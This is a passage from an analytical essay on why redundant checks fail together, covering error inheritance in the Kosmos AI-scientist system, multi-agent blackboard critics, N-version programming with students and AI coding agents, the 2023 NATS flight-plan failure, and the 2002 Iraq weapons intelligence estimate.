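Errors inherited from the world model are a possible but unconfirmed explanation for the low synthesis figure. If each synthesis statement depends on one analysis and one claim from the literature, with independent errors, both are right about 70% of the time (0.855 × 0.821). Even flawless reasoning would then start from at least one false premise in about 30% of cases.

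But the judges probably did not count inherited errors. The paper includes the instructions for one of the three reports, a study of how cooling protects the brains of mice. Under these instructions, a judge rating a synthesis statement assumes that the supplied context is correct and decides only whether the inference is reasonable. If the same instructions applied to all three reports, the 57.9% reflects errors of reasoning and gives almost no information about inherited ones.

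The cooled mice had more polyunsaturated fat in one class of membrane fats than mice kept warm, 31% compared with 30%. Kosmos interpreted this as an adaptation that could help preserve the membranes. The judge rejected the statement, accepting the figures but doubting that so small a difference mattered. Mitchener and colleagues likewise attribute the low score to Kosmos's tendency to confuse statistical significance with scientific value.

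The data analysis in the same study contained an error that a shared store could pass on. Kosmos reported a strong correlation between a type of membrane fat and carnosine, a small molecule found in the brain. An expert repeated the analysis and found no significant correlation. An agent had apparently mixed up the values for some of the mice. Another agent that read only a summary of the result could not have noticed the mix-up, and a judge who had to assume that the result was correct would have approved any sensible interpretation of it.

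The share of synthesis statements with both true premises and sound reasoning could therefore be well below 57.9%. If each statement rested on one analysis and one literature claim, the share would be about 41%. This is only an illustration, because some statements have more premises and others may be true despite a false premise. The sample is also small, with 11 of 19 statements judged accurate, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 77%, and the statements are not fully independent. A typical narrative in a Kosmos report makes 25 claims from eight or nine agent runs, so one faulty run can affect about three claims.

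A better test of inheritance would trace each synthesis statement back to its premises and check those as well. This is possible because Kosmos's reports record the source or earlier claim that each claim came from. Researchers could also put a false summary into the world model and count the later tasks and statements that depend on it.

### Who could catch an error

In each known case, the person who caught an error had information from outside the world model. The expert who found the mix-up went back to the data. In a study of heart disease, Kosmos proposed that a genetic variant disrupts the site where a small RNA molecule binds. Human researchers checked databases of predicted binding sites and found none at that position. Kosmos could not make this check because it had no access to public datasets beyond those the user supplied.

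In a third case, scientists studying solar cells warned Kosmos in their instructions that it had previously miscalculated the fill factor, a measure of a cell's quality, from raw measurements. If its result differed from the value in their summary table, it was to use the table unless it could explain the discrepancy. The scientists could notice the error because they had calculated the value separately. Their correction removes a known error, but it also makes every agent rely on one table, so a mistake in the table would probably reach all of them.

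Checking every claim this way is slow because a run produces three or four narratives of 25 claims each, or 75 to 100 claims in total. At the measured accuracy, about 15 to 20 of them are wrong, and Mitchener and colleagues know of no reliable automated way to identify them. *When AI Does Science* (2025), in which outside researchers tested three Kosmos hypotheses in radiation biology, therefore treats Kosmos's output as preliminary hypotheses that need auditing.

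### Running Kosmos again

Running Kosmos a second time is another way to look for errors. Each run builds its own world model, so a false summary from the first run cannot carry over to the second. But both runs use the same dataset, objective, underlying models and software. In a study of connections between neurons, for instance, Kosmos used a statistical package with known faults, which returned impossible values for several datasets. A second run with the same package could well repeat the error.

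Separate runs may also have too little in common to check each other. Mitchener and colleagues say that runs may not converge on the same discoveries, and that the wording of the objective affects the direction of research. Rodriques and Hinks write that Edison often repeats a run to explore different lines of inquiry. But if one run studies flippases and another studies energy use, their reports don't contradict each other even if one is wrong. They are like the workers in the due-diligence experiment who read different folders.

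If two runs do address the same statement, their errors may still be correlated. Kosmos's error rate for data analysis happens to equal that of the pump agents, so both runs would be wrong about 2% of the time if their errors were independent, and about 6% if their errors were as correlated as those of agents with one shared source. The paper gives no figures for estimating the correlation for Kosmos.

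In one of their more targeted checks, the researchers gave five new runs of the analysis agent the data from the Alzheimer's protein study and Kosmos's claim that the decline of certain proteins accelerated at a particular point. The claim included the exact position of that point and the size of the acceleration. All five runs supported it. Such runs can catch coding errors, but they used the same data and were told which answer to look for. Asking an open question, such as whether the decline was steady, would have made them more independent.

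Two other checks made more important changes, one to the dataset and one to the models. For the study of ageing mice, the researchers analysed another group's dataset and found the same pattern, though weaker, so the finding no longer depends on one dataset. For the study of neuron connections, they repeated the run with models trained before the original human results came out, and Kosmos reached both main findings again. The models are therefore unlikely to have simply memorised the answer, but an error in the data would have affected both runs.

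### Critics that read the same board

Some systems include checkers among the agents that share the knowledge base. Han and Zhang built a blackboard that language-model agents share instead of keeping separate memories. In each round, a control unit chooses which agents act, and each chosen agent reads the whole board and writes its output back. The process ends when a "decider" agent gives a final answer, or after four rounds. Besides subject experts, the group includes a critic that points out errors, a cleaner that deletes useless or redundant messages, and a conflict-resolver that looks for contradictions. When the conflict-resolver finds one, it names the agents involved, and they discuss it privately before writing new messages.

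The system averaged 81.7% on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. This was a small gain of 1.6 points over Qwen, the better of its two underlying models, which scored 80.1% by itself when asked to reason step by step. Han and Zhang did not test the system without the critic or the conflict-resolver, so it is unknown how much these components contributed. Raising the limit on discussion from four rounds to eight improved accuracy in mathematics but reduced it on general knowledge and difficult science questions.

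A critic can find an error if the board contains the information it needs. In these benchmarks the board usually does, because it includes the question and the critic can redo the calculation. The critic can also use knowledge from its own training, but with two models assigned at random, it has an even chance of running on the same model as the agent it criticises. A critic that read Kosmos's summary of the carnosine correlation would be less able to find the error, because the claim was plausible and only the data on individual mice showed that it was wrong.

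The conflict-resolver depends even more on the board, because it needs two messages that disagree. If one agent posts a false claim and the others build on it, the conflict-resolver has no conflict to find. Han and Zhang's results suggest that this happened. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, all agents agreed on 89.8% of questions, but the majority answer was right on only 85.2%. The agents were therefore unanimously wrong on at least 4.6%, or about 50 of the 1,140 questions, though some of these may be mistakes in the benchmark's answer key.

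The cleaner could make errors harder to find. If two agents reach the same result independently, the second message looks redundant, yet it is evidence that the first was right. A correct minority view might also look useless. Han and Zhang found that accuracy fell slightly when the cleaner only marked messages instead of deleting them, but the differences were only about nine questions on MMLU, eight in mathematics and one in science. Hearsay-II could keep a rival hypothesis until new evidence arrived, but agents in Han and Zhang's system cannot return to a message once the cleaner has deleted it.

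Checks that bring in new information avoid some of these problems. *ARIADNE* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a blackboard to write programs for coding contests. Wei, Chen and colleagues warn that in blackboard systems an early choice of strategy can dominate later work. In their system, agents run each draft program against tests and write the failures on the board, so a program that looks right to every agent can still fail. But agents write some of the tests, and the evaluation uses a description of the problem stored on the board. If that description is wrong, the program and the agents' tests may be wrong in the same way, though the contest's own sample tests don't have this weakness.

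### The 2026 redesign

Edison has since rebuilt Kosmos so that people can correct it during a run, which the 2025 version did not allow. *How We Built Kosmos* (White, Skarlinski and colleagues, 2026) describes the world model as now part of a persistent agent that writes code and discusses the work with its users. The agent can start several subagents at once, for example to run ten literature searches, and these work on separate virtual computers with a shared filesystem. *Building AI-Native Biopharma* (Rodriques, 2026) adds that Kosmos can now draw on a company's own laboratory notebooks, test results and other data.

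A researcher who knows that two samples were swapped can now tell Kosmos before it builds further work on them. The shared filesystem might also let a subagent open the original data instead of relying on a summary, though White and colleagues don't say how often this happens. They describe the world model differently, as the agent's predictions of how experiments will turn out. Testing those predictions in a laboratory would provide a check from outside the store. Neither post gives accuracy figures for the new version or compares it with a version without a world model.

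In the 2025 version, a false summary could mislead only the run that produced it, unless someone reused the report. The new agent keeps working after it answers a question and can move from one project to the next, so a false entry may last much longer. Rodriques also says partner companies can train the underlying models on their own experimental and reasoning data. The models may learn any errors in those data, and correcting the entry in the store would then not be enough.

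## Redundant software that failed together

A second run of Kosmos can repeat an error from the first because both runs use the same data and models. Software engineers met a similar problem decades earlier, when they tried to make programs more reliable by writing them several times. In N-version programming, which Chen and Avizienis proposed in 1978, N teams separately write the same program from one specification. All the versions run on every input, and a voter selects the majority's answer. With three versions, a fault in one does no harm as long as the other two are right.

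The method depends on the versions failing on different inputs. If three versions each fail independently on one input in a thousand, a majority fails on about three inputs in a million. Some engineers thought such redundancy would make careful development less necessary. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, mention a suggestion to get software by mail order from hobbyists.

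### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption. They had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each write a program for an imaginary anti-missile system. The program receives up to 100 radar points, works out which of 15 conditions they meet, and decides whether to launch an interceptor. One condition concerns whether points fit inside a circle of a given size.

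The students all worked from one specification and were told not to discuss the project, though they could consult any books. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a shared set could have removed the same fault from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran the versions on a million random inputs and compared 241 output values with those of a "gold" program from an earlier study. Any difference counted as a failure.

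Each version was very reliable on its own. Six never failed, and the other 21 were right on more than 99% of inputs. On average, a version failed on about 700 inputs in a million.

Under the independence hypothesis, if version i fails with probability pᵢ, the probability that none of the 27 versions fails is (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₂₇). Subtracting both this and the probability that exactly one fails from 1 gives the probability that two or more fail on the same input. According to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), two or more versions should have failed together on 127 of the million inputs by this calculation, but they did so on 1,255.

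The prediction was even further off for failures shared by three or more versions. If the versions failed independently at their measured rates, such failures would occur on less than one input in a million, but they occurred on 704 inputs. On two inputs, eight of the 27 versions failed.

Voting still helped a great deal. The published counts imply that a majority vote among three versions fails on about 37 inputs in a million, averaged over every possible trio, while a single version fails 19 times as often. If the versions had failed independently, the vote would have failed on about one input in a million.

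Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, about half of which involved more than one version. For instance, a program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by computing the angle at one of them. The points lie on a line if the angle is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot one of these cases. One version failed 231 times for this reason and another failed 37 times. The first failed every time the second did. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is valid in exact mathematics but not when a computer rounds the numbers.

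Faults that occurred in only one version included simple slips, such as an "i" where a "j" belonged. The shared faults that Knight and Leveson describe came from misunderstandings of geometry or computer arithmetic. Working at different universities and having more experience did little to prevent shared faults. In a preliminary analysis, every shared fault appeared in versions from both universities, and the version by the most experienced real-time programmer contained several of them.

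### The dispute over the experiment

Avizienis and three of his former students, Kelly, Lyu and Joseph, rejected the experiment as a test of N-version programming. Knight and Leveson (1990) quote and answer their objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

Critics complained that the students had worked casually, without a required development method, and that 200 tests were too few. Knight and Leveson respond that the 200 tests were only an entry check, run after the students had done their own testing. They add that their programs were more reliable than those in the critics' own experiments, wherever failure rates were available to compare. They also cite a study by Shimeall and Leveson in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused correlated failures, perhaps because testers overlook the same cases as programmers.

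In their own study of flight-control software in six programming languages, the critics removed 82 faults before acceptance and found only one identical pair. But different faults can make programs fail on the same input, as Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) explain in a separate analysis of the 27 versions. Counting identical faults therefore doesn't test whether programs fail independently. Kelly was later part of a NASA-led team that did test independence, using 20 programs from four universities, and also rejected it.

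Joseph objects that a voter chooses a wrong answer only if versions make similar errors. If they fail in different ways, there is no majority, and the system can at least report a problem. Knight and Leveson reply that a system that produces no answer has also failed. A better argument in the same paper is that the results did not change when they repeated the vote separately for each of the 241 output values. Each value is either true or false, so versions that failed together must usually have had the same value wrong, and two of them would have outvoted a correct third.

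Knight and Leveson concluded only that independence did not hold for this program, and that reliability estimates that assume independence may be too optimistic. None of the objections they quote undermines that conclusion. The critics were right that a student exercise cannot establish failure rates for industrial software, but Knight and Leveson didn't claim that it could.

### Why separate work does not give separate errors

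Eckhardt and Lee had published a mathematical explanation in 1985. Consider all the programs that people might write from a specification, and let t(x) be the chance that a randomly chosen one fails on input x. Two programmers who work separately produce two random programs, so the chance that both fail on that particular input is t(x) × t(x). Averaging over all inputs gives

chance that both fail = mean of t² = (mean of t)² + variance of t.

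Independence predicts only the squared mean. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. So if some inputs are harder than others, separately written programs fail together more often than independence predicts, even if their programmers have never met.

Suppose 90% of inputs are easy, with t = 0.01, and 10% are hard, with t = 0.21. A program then fails on 3% of inputs on average (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.21). If failures were independent, two programs would fail together on 0.09% of inputs. The actual rate is the mean of t², which is 0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.0441 = 0.0045, or 0.45%, five times as much. The difference, 0.36%, is the variance of t. Once one program has failed, the input is probably hard, so the chance that the second program also fails rises from 3% to 15%.

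In 1989, Littlewood and Miller extended the model to programs written by different methods, such as different languages or design techniques. If A and B are the methods, an input can be hard for one and easy for the other, and

chance that both fail = (mean of t for A) × (mean of t for B) + covariance of the two.

A covariance can be zero or, unlike a variance, negative. Suppose method A has the failure rates above, while method B fails on 3% of inputs regardless of how hard they are for A. The covariance is then zero, and the two programs fail together on 0.09% of inputs, as independence predicts. If B instead has the same failure rates as A but finds a different 10% of inputs hard, both fail on only 0.05% (0.8 × 0.0001 + 0.2 × 0.0021). The covariance is then −0.04%, and the programs fail together less often than independent ones would.

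This gives engineers a reason to vary the method deliberately instead of just keeping the teams apart. But they can't tell from the model which methods have different hard inputs. For example, switching programming languages probably won't help someone who has misunderstood the geometry.

### The specification as a common source

Using different methods also can't correct an error in the specification. If the specification is wrong for one input in a thousand, every program that follows it is wrong on those inputs, and the joint failure rate in the last example rises from 0.05% to about 0.15%.

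Knight and Leveson did not think their specification was to blame for the shared faults, because they had revised it after an earlier project exposed ambiguities. However, their experiment could not have detected a mistaken requirement, because the gold program followed the same requirements. A version that implemented the mistake would have counted as correct, and only someone who knew what the system was supposed to do could have noticed.

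Engineers have also tried writing several specifications. Kelly and Avizienis used three, in different specification languages, but the same person wrote them all, so any misunderstanding could appear in each. Ramamoorthy and colleagues had two specifications written independently and used formal mathematical methods to check them against each other before any programming began. This can expose an error in either specification, unless both writers made the same mistake.

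### Versions written by AI

N-version programming remained rare partly because writing a program three times costs about three times as much as writing it once. AI has made extra versions cheap, and two studies in 2026 tested whether they fail independently.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the 1986 experiment with the original specification. They used 23 models in five coding tools, including Claude Code, Codex and Gemini, and had each model write the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 entry tests and went on to be tested on a million random inputs.

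| | Students, 1986 | AI agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Versions tested | 27 | 48 |
| Versions that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Average failures per version, per million inputs | 702 | 387 |
| Inputs on which two or more versions failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| The same, if failures were independent | 127 | 115 |
| Chance that another version fails where one has failed | 1.8% | about 15% |
| Average failures of a three-version majority, per million inputs | 37 | 131 |

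The AI versions failed less often individually, but a majority vote among three of them failed more than three times as often as a vote among three of the students' versions. (The chance of a second failure and the students' voting figure were calculated from the published counts.) The comparison is rough because each experiment drew its own random inputs. The likely reason for the difference is that many AI versions failed on the same inputs, since the counts that Ron and colleagues report fit a population in which 18 of the 48 versions fail on the same 419 inputs.

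Those 419 inputs account for about 157 of the average version's 387 failures. Voting reduces these 157 only to 131, because two of the 18 faulty versions often end up in the same trio. It removes nearly all the other failures, most of which come from a single version that failed 10,469 times. Ron and colleagues present the fall from 387 to 131 as evidence that redundancy is useful. It clearly is for individual faults, but it achieved little against the shared one. If more than half of the versions had contained the shared fault, voting would have increased the failures it caused.

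The fault is in the circle condition, where many versions computed the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. The points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), for example, fit inside a circle of radius 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. This mistake appeared in all three programming languages and in several of the coding tools. A fault that affects 419 inputs in a million has about an 8% chance of showing up in 200 random tests, so most such versions passed the entry check.

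Ron and colleagues trace most of the failures to weaknesses in the specification. That seems too harsh on the specification here, since whether points fit inside a circle has only one correct answer. They did find a real ambiguity in two conditions about angles, which caused some versions written by Gemini 3.1 Pro to fail.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested a wider range of tasks. Twelve models wrote programs for 224 contest problems in five languages and with three kinds of prompt. The researchers discarded programs that failed basic tests, then simulated majority votes among the rest. On average, a single program solved its problem completely 88% of the time, a majority vote among three programs 90%, and a vote among five 91%. The improvement was 43% of what independent failures would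 have given with three programs, and 44% with five.

When all three programs came from the same model, voting achieved only 27% of the possible improvement. Mixing languages helped slightly, and changing the prompt hardly helped. The choice of models mattered much more, and voting among programs from the least correlated pair, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, achieved 59%. Yet no combination beat the best single model. GPT-OSS alone solved 98% of the problems for which its programs passed the basic tests, while the best pair reached 97%.

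The comparison with independence assumes that all tests of the same type are equally hard, as Nogueira and colleagues acknowledge. Some of the measured correlation therefore reflects differences in difficulty. In Eckhardt and Lee's model, these differences are why separate programs fail together, so this correlation reduces the value of voting as much as a copied mistake would.

Different failures can also have a common cause. On one problem about the layout of a grid, 34 partly correct programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most relied on overall quantities such as the grid's size and ignored the layout. An engineer who looked only at the test results would have overestimated how varied these programs were.

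Newer models have since replaced many of those in both studies and probably make fewer errors, but those errors are not necessarily less correlated. Nogueira and colleagues found that the strongest models shared fewer failures with other models, but that separate programs from the same strong model still tended to fail together.

### The air traffic failure of 28 August 2023

Many redundant systems run the same version of the software on every unit. NATS, which manages air traffic in the UK, had a backup for its flight plan processing system. The backup had its own hardware, power supply, data feed and equipment room, but ran the same software as the main unit. This setup protects well against a broken machine, and controllers get the same routes from either unit. On 28 August 2023, a busy public holiday, one flight plan stopped both units in about 20 seconds.

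The plan was for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris and complied with international rules. Eurocontrol, which distributes flight plans in Europe, converted it to another format and added more waypoints (named points along the route), as it normally does. The NATS system then had to find the part of the route in UK airspace.

The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) describes what happened next. The software found the point where the flight would enter UK airspace, then looked for the exit point. It accepted only waypoints that were also in the airline's original plan, so it rejected the first two candidates, which Eurocontrol had added. The third was Deauville in France, whose code is DVL. The original plan also contained DVL, but there it meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The software treated the two as the same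 place, which put the flight's exit from UK airspace before its entry.

The primary unit classified this as impossible, raised an alarm and disconnected itself. The backup took over, received the same plan and disconnected for the same reason. Staff could enter only about 60 plans an hour by hand, while the system normally handled 700 to 800 in busy periods.

Restarting the system didn't help, because the message switch that supplied it kept each plan in its queue until the system had finished processing it. Each time the connection came back, the switch sent the same plan again. NATS's engineers called the manufacturer after four hours, and within about twenty minutes the manufacturer had worked out that the waiting messages needed to be moved to another queue. The engineers understood each system, but the manufacturer knew more about how the two interacted.

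The failure affected more than 700,000 passengers, about 300,000 of whom had their flights cancelled. The review estimates that it cost airlines about £65 million, and that the total cost was probably between £75 million and £100 million.

### Why the system stopped

The system stopped because its designers wanted to keep wrong routes from reaching controllers. NATS argues in its investigation that every flight plan must be processed and understood, since controllers need accurate information about each aircraft. It told the review panel that the software could not determine whether one plan or many were affected, so skipping a plan and continuing was not practical. The system's manufacturer added that later messages update earlier ones, so a missing message could corrupt the record. The failure directly caused no safety incidents that day.

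The panel still concluded that the system should have been able to set the plan aside. The manufacturer agreed that, with hindsight, the backup should not have received data that had already stopped the primary unit. This seems right. Safety is a good reason to withhold an impossible route from controllers, but not a reason to have a second copy of the same software try to process it.

An addendum to the review further weakens NATS's case. Tests in June 2024 showed that the original 2018 software would have sent this plan to staff for manual processing and carried on with the others, because it contained a check that recognised the result as nonsensical. The manufacturer rewrote much of the software in 2021, and the new version lacked the check, which NATS had not known existed. A backup still running the old software might have kept working, although it would have needed updating for the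 airspace changes that prompted the rewrite.

In this case the specification was right. NATS had asked for software that could handle duplicate waypoint names, and the manufacturer left out the necessary logic. A second team might have included it. But the manufacturer said it missed the logic partly because the programming was more complex than expected, and in Eckhardt and Lee's model such complexity makes a second team more likely to make a mistake in the same place.

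### The beta-factor model

Reliability engineers often describe common causes with a single number. In the beta-factor model, a fraction β of each unit's failures comes from causes that disable every unit at once, and the rest are independent. If one unit fails with probability p when needed, then for two units

chance that both fail ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)².

Suppose a unit fails one time in a thousand, and 95% of its failures are hardware faults and 5% are software faults like the one at NATS. The backup has the same software and receives the same data, so a software fault disables both units and β is 0.05. Both then fail with probability 0.00005 + 0.0000009, or about 51 times in a million, compared with once in a million if all failures were independent. A third identical unit would make almost no difference, because software faults would still disable all three units 50 times in a million.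 Halving β would nearly halve the risk.

In the table, the chance that a second version fails where one has failed is about 0.02 for two of the students' programs and about 0.15 for two AI versions. For software faults alone at NATS, it was 1.

β is hard to estimate before a common failure has happened. The NATS system had processed more than 15 million flight plans without encountering this one, so its record would have suggested that software faults were no threat to the backup. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify the assumption of independent failures where reliability must be extremely high. For example, critical systems in airliners must fail no more than about once in a billion hours, and a single system would take about 114,000 years to run that long.

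### Dissimilar redundancy and its costs

Engineers can reduce β by making the redundant parts different, an approach called dissimilar redundancy. Knight and Leveson describe several examples from the 1980s. In the Airbus A310, two programs on different microprocessors controlled the wing slats and flaps. If their outputs differed by more than a set amount, the system disconnected, and backup procedures allowed the aircraft to land safely. Swedish State Railways used two programs for signalling around Gothenburg, and any disagreement turned the signals red. Engineers also proposed dual programs to shut down nuclear reactors.

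The first two systems don't need a majority, because they can fall back on a safe state when the programs disagree. They are dangerous only if both programs are wrong in the same way. Two of the students' programs, chosen at random, would both have failed on about 13 inputs in a million, compared with about 700 for one program. Exactly one of the two would have failed on about 1,380, and each of those disagreements would have stopped the system. The pair would have been much safer than a single program but would have stopped about twice as often as a single program failed. A railway can tolerate some unnecessary red signals, but one stop at NATS cost tens of millions of pounds.

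NATS uses different software for its most safety-critical functions, such as radar and radio communication with aircraft. It told the panel that the main obstacle to doing so elsewhere is the cost of developing, integrating and checking the additional software. Neither NATS nor the manufacturer knew of any air traffic organisation that used different software for flight plans. NATS also estimated that entering 80% of the usual number of plans by hand would take about 200 more people, at £10.75 million a year. One failure like the one in 2023 costs as much as seven to nine years of that staffing, and the system had run for almost five years before it happened. Setting aside a plan that has already stopped the primary unit would probably be much cheaper than adding different software or more staff.

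Two correct programs may also appear to disagree because they round numbers differently. To prevent this, Knight and Leveson gave all their students the same function for comparing numbers. In the critics' flight-control study, the specification ran to 64 pages and prescribed many of the algorithms, partly because the outputs had to match. Prescribing algorithms makes the versions easier to compare, but an error in a prescribed algorithm will appear in every version, and comparing them cannot reveal it.

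## The 2002 intelligence estimate on Iraq's weapons

The United States divides intelligence work among many agencies, partly so that one can correct another's mistakes. In October 2002 these agencies jointly assessed Iraq's nuclear, biological and chemical weapons in a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative kind of report. They had "high confidence" that Iraq possessed biological and chemical weapons, and "moderate confidence" that it was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The United States invaded in March 2003. The Iraq Survey Group, which then searched for the weapons, found no stockpiles and no active programmes. Iraq had apparently given up all three kinds of weapon in the early 1990s.

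Two official inquiries examined the error. The Senate Intelligence Committee published its *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* in 2004. The WMD Commission, a presidential panel led by Charles Robb and Laurence Silberman, published its *Case Study* in 2005.

An estimate normally takes months, but a senator asked for this one within three weeks. The officers in charge assembled the draft largely from papers the agencies had already written, and held one all-day meeting to settle differences. They skipped the usual review by outside experts. A senior official told the Senate Intelligence Committee that such experts would have been an "amen chorus", because nobody held a different view. More reviewers might have changed nothing, but their agreement would have added little certainty because, like Dietrich and List's jurors, they would have judged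 the same evidence.

### One informant, almost a hundred reports

The most alarming claim about biological weapons was that Iraq made them in mobile laboratories. It came almost entirely from an Iraqi chemical engineer, code-named Curveball, whom Germany's Federal Intelligence Service (BND) had questioned. According to the Iraq Survey Group (2004), he said Iraq had built seven mobile units and that three had begun production.

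The BND passed his statements to the Defense HUMINT Service, which collects information from human sources for the Pentagon, but did not let the Americans interview him. Defense HUMINT sent almost 100 reports from him to the other agencies between January 2000 and September 2001. Earlier estimates had concluded that Iraq could have biological weapons, but in 2002 the agencies wrote that it "has" them, mainly because of Curveball.

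The drafters attributed the mobile laboratories to "multiple sensitive sources". The WMD Commission lists four.

| Source | Reports on mobile laboratories | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Curveball | Almost 100 | The CIA judged them fabricated and withdrew them in May 2004 |
| A second asylum seeker | 1 | He took back his statement in October 2003 |
| A source from the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group | 1 | Defense HUMINT had declared him a fabricator in May 2002, before the estimate |
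| A fourth source | 1 | US agencies could not learn who had supplied the information |

If Curveball's reports were all true or all false together, and the other three reports were independent, then the 103 reports carried as much information as 1.06 independent ones, by the formula for the effective number of votes. Counting people instead of reports would have given four sources, or three without the known fabricator.

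For most CIA reports, analysts could not tell whether a series came from one person repeating himself or from several people who agreed. Foreign services could also mistake one source for several when they exchanged reports without naming their sources. The commission gives this exchange as one reason Western services seemed to agree about Iraq.

### Where the doubts stopped

People who dealt with Curveball or his handlers had doubts early on. An American official who met him in May 2000 noticed that he had a hangover and spoke excellent English, although the BND had said he spoke none. In early 2001 the BND couldn't find him and called him "out of control". In April 2002 another foreign service wrote that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators, though it was inclined to believe much of his story. That autumn, a BND representative told a CIA division chief that Curveball had had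 a nervous breakdown and might be making things up. He added that the BND would officially deny saying this.

Drogin and Goetz interviewed five BND officials for the *Los Angeles Times*. The officials said they had warned the Americans that Curveball never claimed to have made germ weapons or seen anyone make them. Their account is hard to reconcile with the commission's finding that he claimed to have been present when a production accident killed 12 workers.

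Satellite images also counted against him, because they showed a wall across the path that the mobile units supposedly used at one site. Analysts at WINPAC, the CIA's centre for weapons intelligence, discounted the images and speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to deceive the satellites.

The doubts were not passed on with the reports, partly because each group thought checking was someone else's job. Defense HUMINT considered itself a mere "conduit" and left it to analysts to judge whether Curveball was telling the truth. The analysts could judge whether his designs would work, but not whether he had been where he said he was. When they called him "credible", they apparently meant only that his account was technically plausible. Most readers would have taken it to mean he was reliable.

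The CIA's operations staff, who handle relations with foreign services, knew more about Curveball but less about how much depended on him. The division chief thought the BND's warning was "no big deal" because he assumed there was other evidence. The CIA shared its internal messages about Curveball with its own weapons analysts, who remained convinced, but not with analysts at other agencies.

In December 2002 an assistant to the CIA's deputy director called a meeting at which an operations officer and a WINPAC analyst argued about Curveball. The assistant relied on the analyst, whom he regarded as the "master" of the case. His summary listed several reasons to believe Curveball, including that American contractors had replicated the laboratory design and found that it worked. But the arms control expert Milton Leitenberg later concluded that nobody had built even a mock-up, according to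 the Federation of American Scientists. There were apparently only drawings, which could not confirm that such laboratories existed.

Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the mobile laboratories to the United Nations in February 2003. The division chief says he had warned the CIA's director and deputy director. The deputy director does not remember such a warning, and the director denies that he and the division chief discussed Curveball. The commission found no evidence that the CIA's leaders passed the doubts on to Powell.

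An official correction can fail to reach readers, as happened with the Iraqi National Congress source. Defense HUMINT announced that he was a fabricator but did not withdraw his report or attach the warning to it, so analysts had to remember the notice and recognise the report as his. Within two months they were using the report again, and it ended up in both the estimate and Powell's speech.

The CIA finally interviewed Curveball in March 2004, and he couldn't explain the wall. Travel records had already shown that he was outside Iraq at the time of the supposed accident. The satellite images had been available since 2001, so there was at least one good way to test his story without access to him.

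### Layering

Both inquiries describe an error they call layering, in which analysts base a judgement on earlier judgements without carrying over their uncertainty. The Senate committee's main example is the claim that Iraq had resumed making chemical weapons and held up to 500 tonnes of chemical agents. Analysts had seen a type of tanker truck in satellite images and treated it as a possible sign of chemical or biological activity. They inferred from the trucks that Iraq was moving chemical weapons between depots, and then inferred from those movements that it had recently produced more. The estimate gave readers the conclusion without this chain of reasoning.

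Suppose each of the three steps had an 80% chance of being right if the previous one was. The whole chain then has a 51% chance of being right (0.8³), but an analyst who treats the first two steps as facts will report 80%. The conclusion could still be true for some other reason, but the analyst would need evidence of that reason.

The false impression grew stronger because satellites photographed suspected weapons sites more than twice as often in 2002 as in 2001, and the analysts did not know how much coverage had increased. They saw more activity and concluded that Iraq was doing more, but some or all of the increase may have come from the additional pictures.

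Layering also spread Curveball's influence to subjects he had not reported on. A senior analyst told the commission that he and other chemical weapons specialists had been "drifting" towards the view that Iraq did not have much of a chemical programme. They changed their minds because of Curveball's reports, reasoning that a country hiding biological weapons was probably hiding chemical weapons too. The biological and chemical assessments then agreed partly because one had influenced the other.

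### The aluminium tubes

On nuclear weapons, some agencies did object. Iraq had been trying to buy large numbers of high-strength aluminium tubes, and in 2001 the agencies obtained samples from an intercepted shipment. The CIA concluded that the tubes were for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. The Department of Energy, which has the government's main nuclear expertise, thought they were probably for rockets. The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research agreed with the Energy Department.

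The Energy Department considered the tubes too narrow and their walls too thick for good centrifuges. Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 centrifuges made from them to produce one bomb a year, more than any country trying to acquire the bomb had ever run. The tubes also had exactly the same dimensions as those in a rocket Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. The CIA considered the price of up to $17.50 per tube suspiciously high, but an American manufacturer quoted the Energy Department $19.27.

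The Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, the government's authority on conventional weapons, supported the CIA by judging the tubes a poor choice for rockets, which made the CIA's analysts more confident. But the center's analysts did not know the dimensions of the Iraqi rocket. The Energy Department had published them in August 2001, in a report the analysts say they never received. The CIA could have discovered the mistake when one of its officers suggested obtaining the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied, but the agency refused because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges.

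Dissent was easier over the tubes because the agencies shared the evidence itself, not just someone's account of it. The Energy Department could have its laboratories test a tube and compare the result with what it knew about centrifuges. With Curveball, other agencies had only his statements, translated and relayed by others. A biologist could judge whether a mobile laboratory would work, but not whether Iraq had one. The people with separate information, the operations officers who dealt with the BND, did object, but the CIA's operations directorate did not take part directly in drafting and coordinating estimates at the time.

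The Air Force's dissent on drones fits this pattern. The other agencies judged that Iraq probably intended its small drones to spread biological agents. The Air Force, which presumably knows more about aircraft, thought this was possible but that other uses were more likely. The Senate committee found that the Air Force had described the evidence more accurately.

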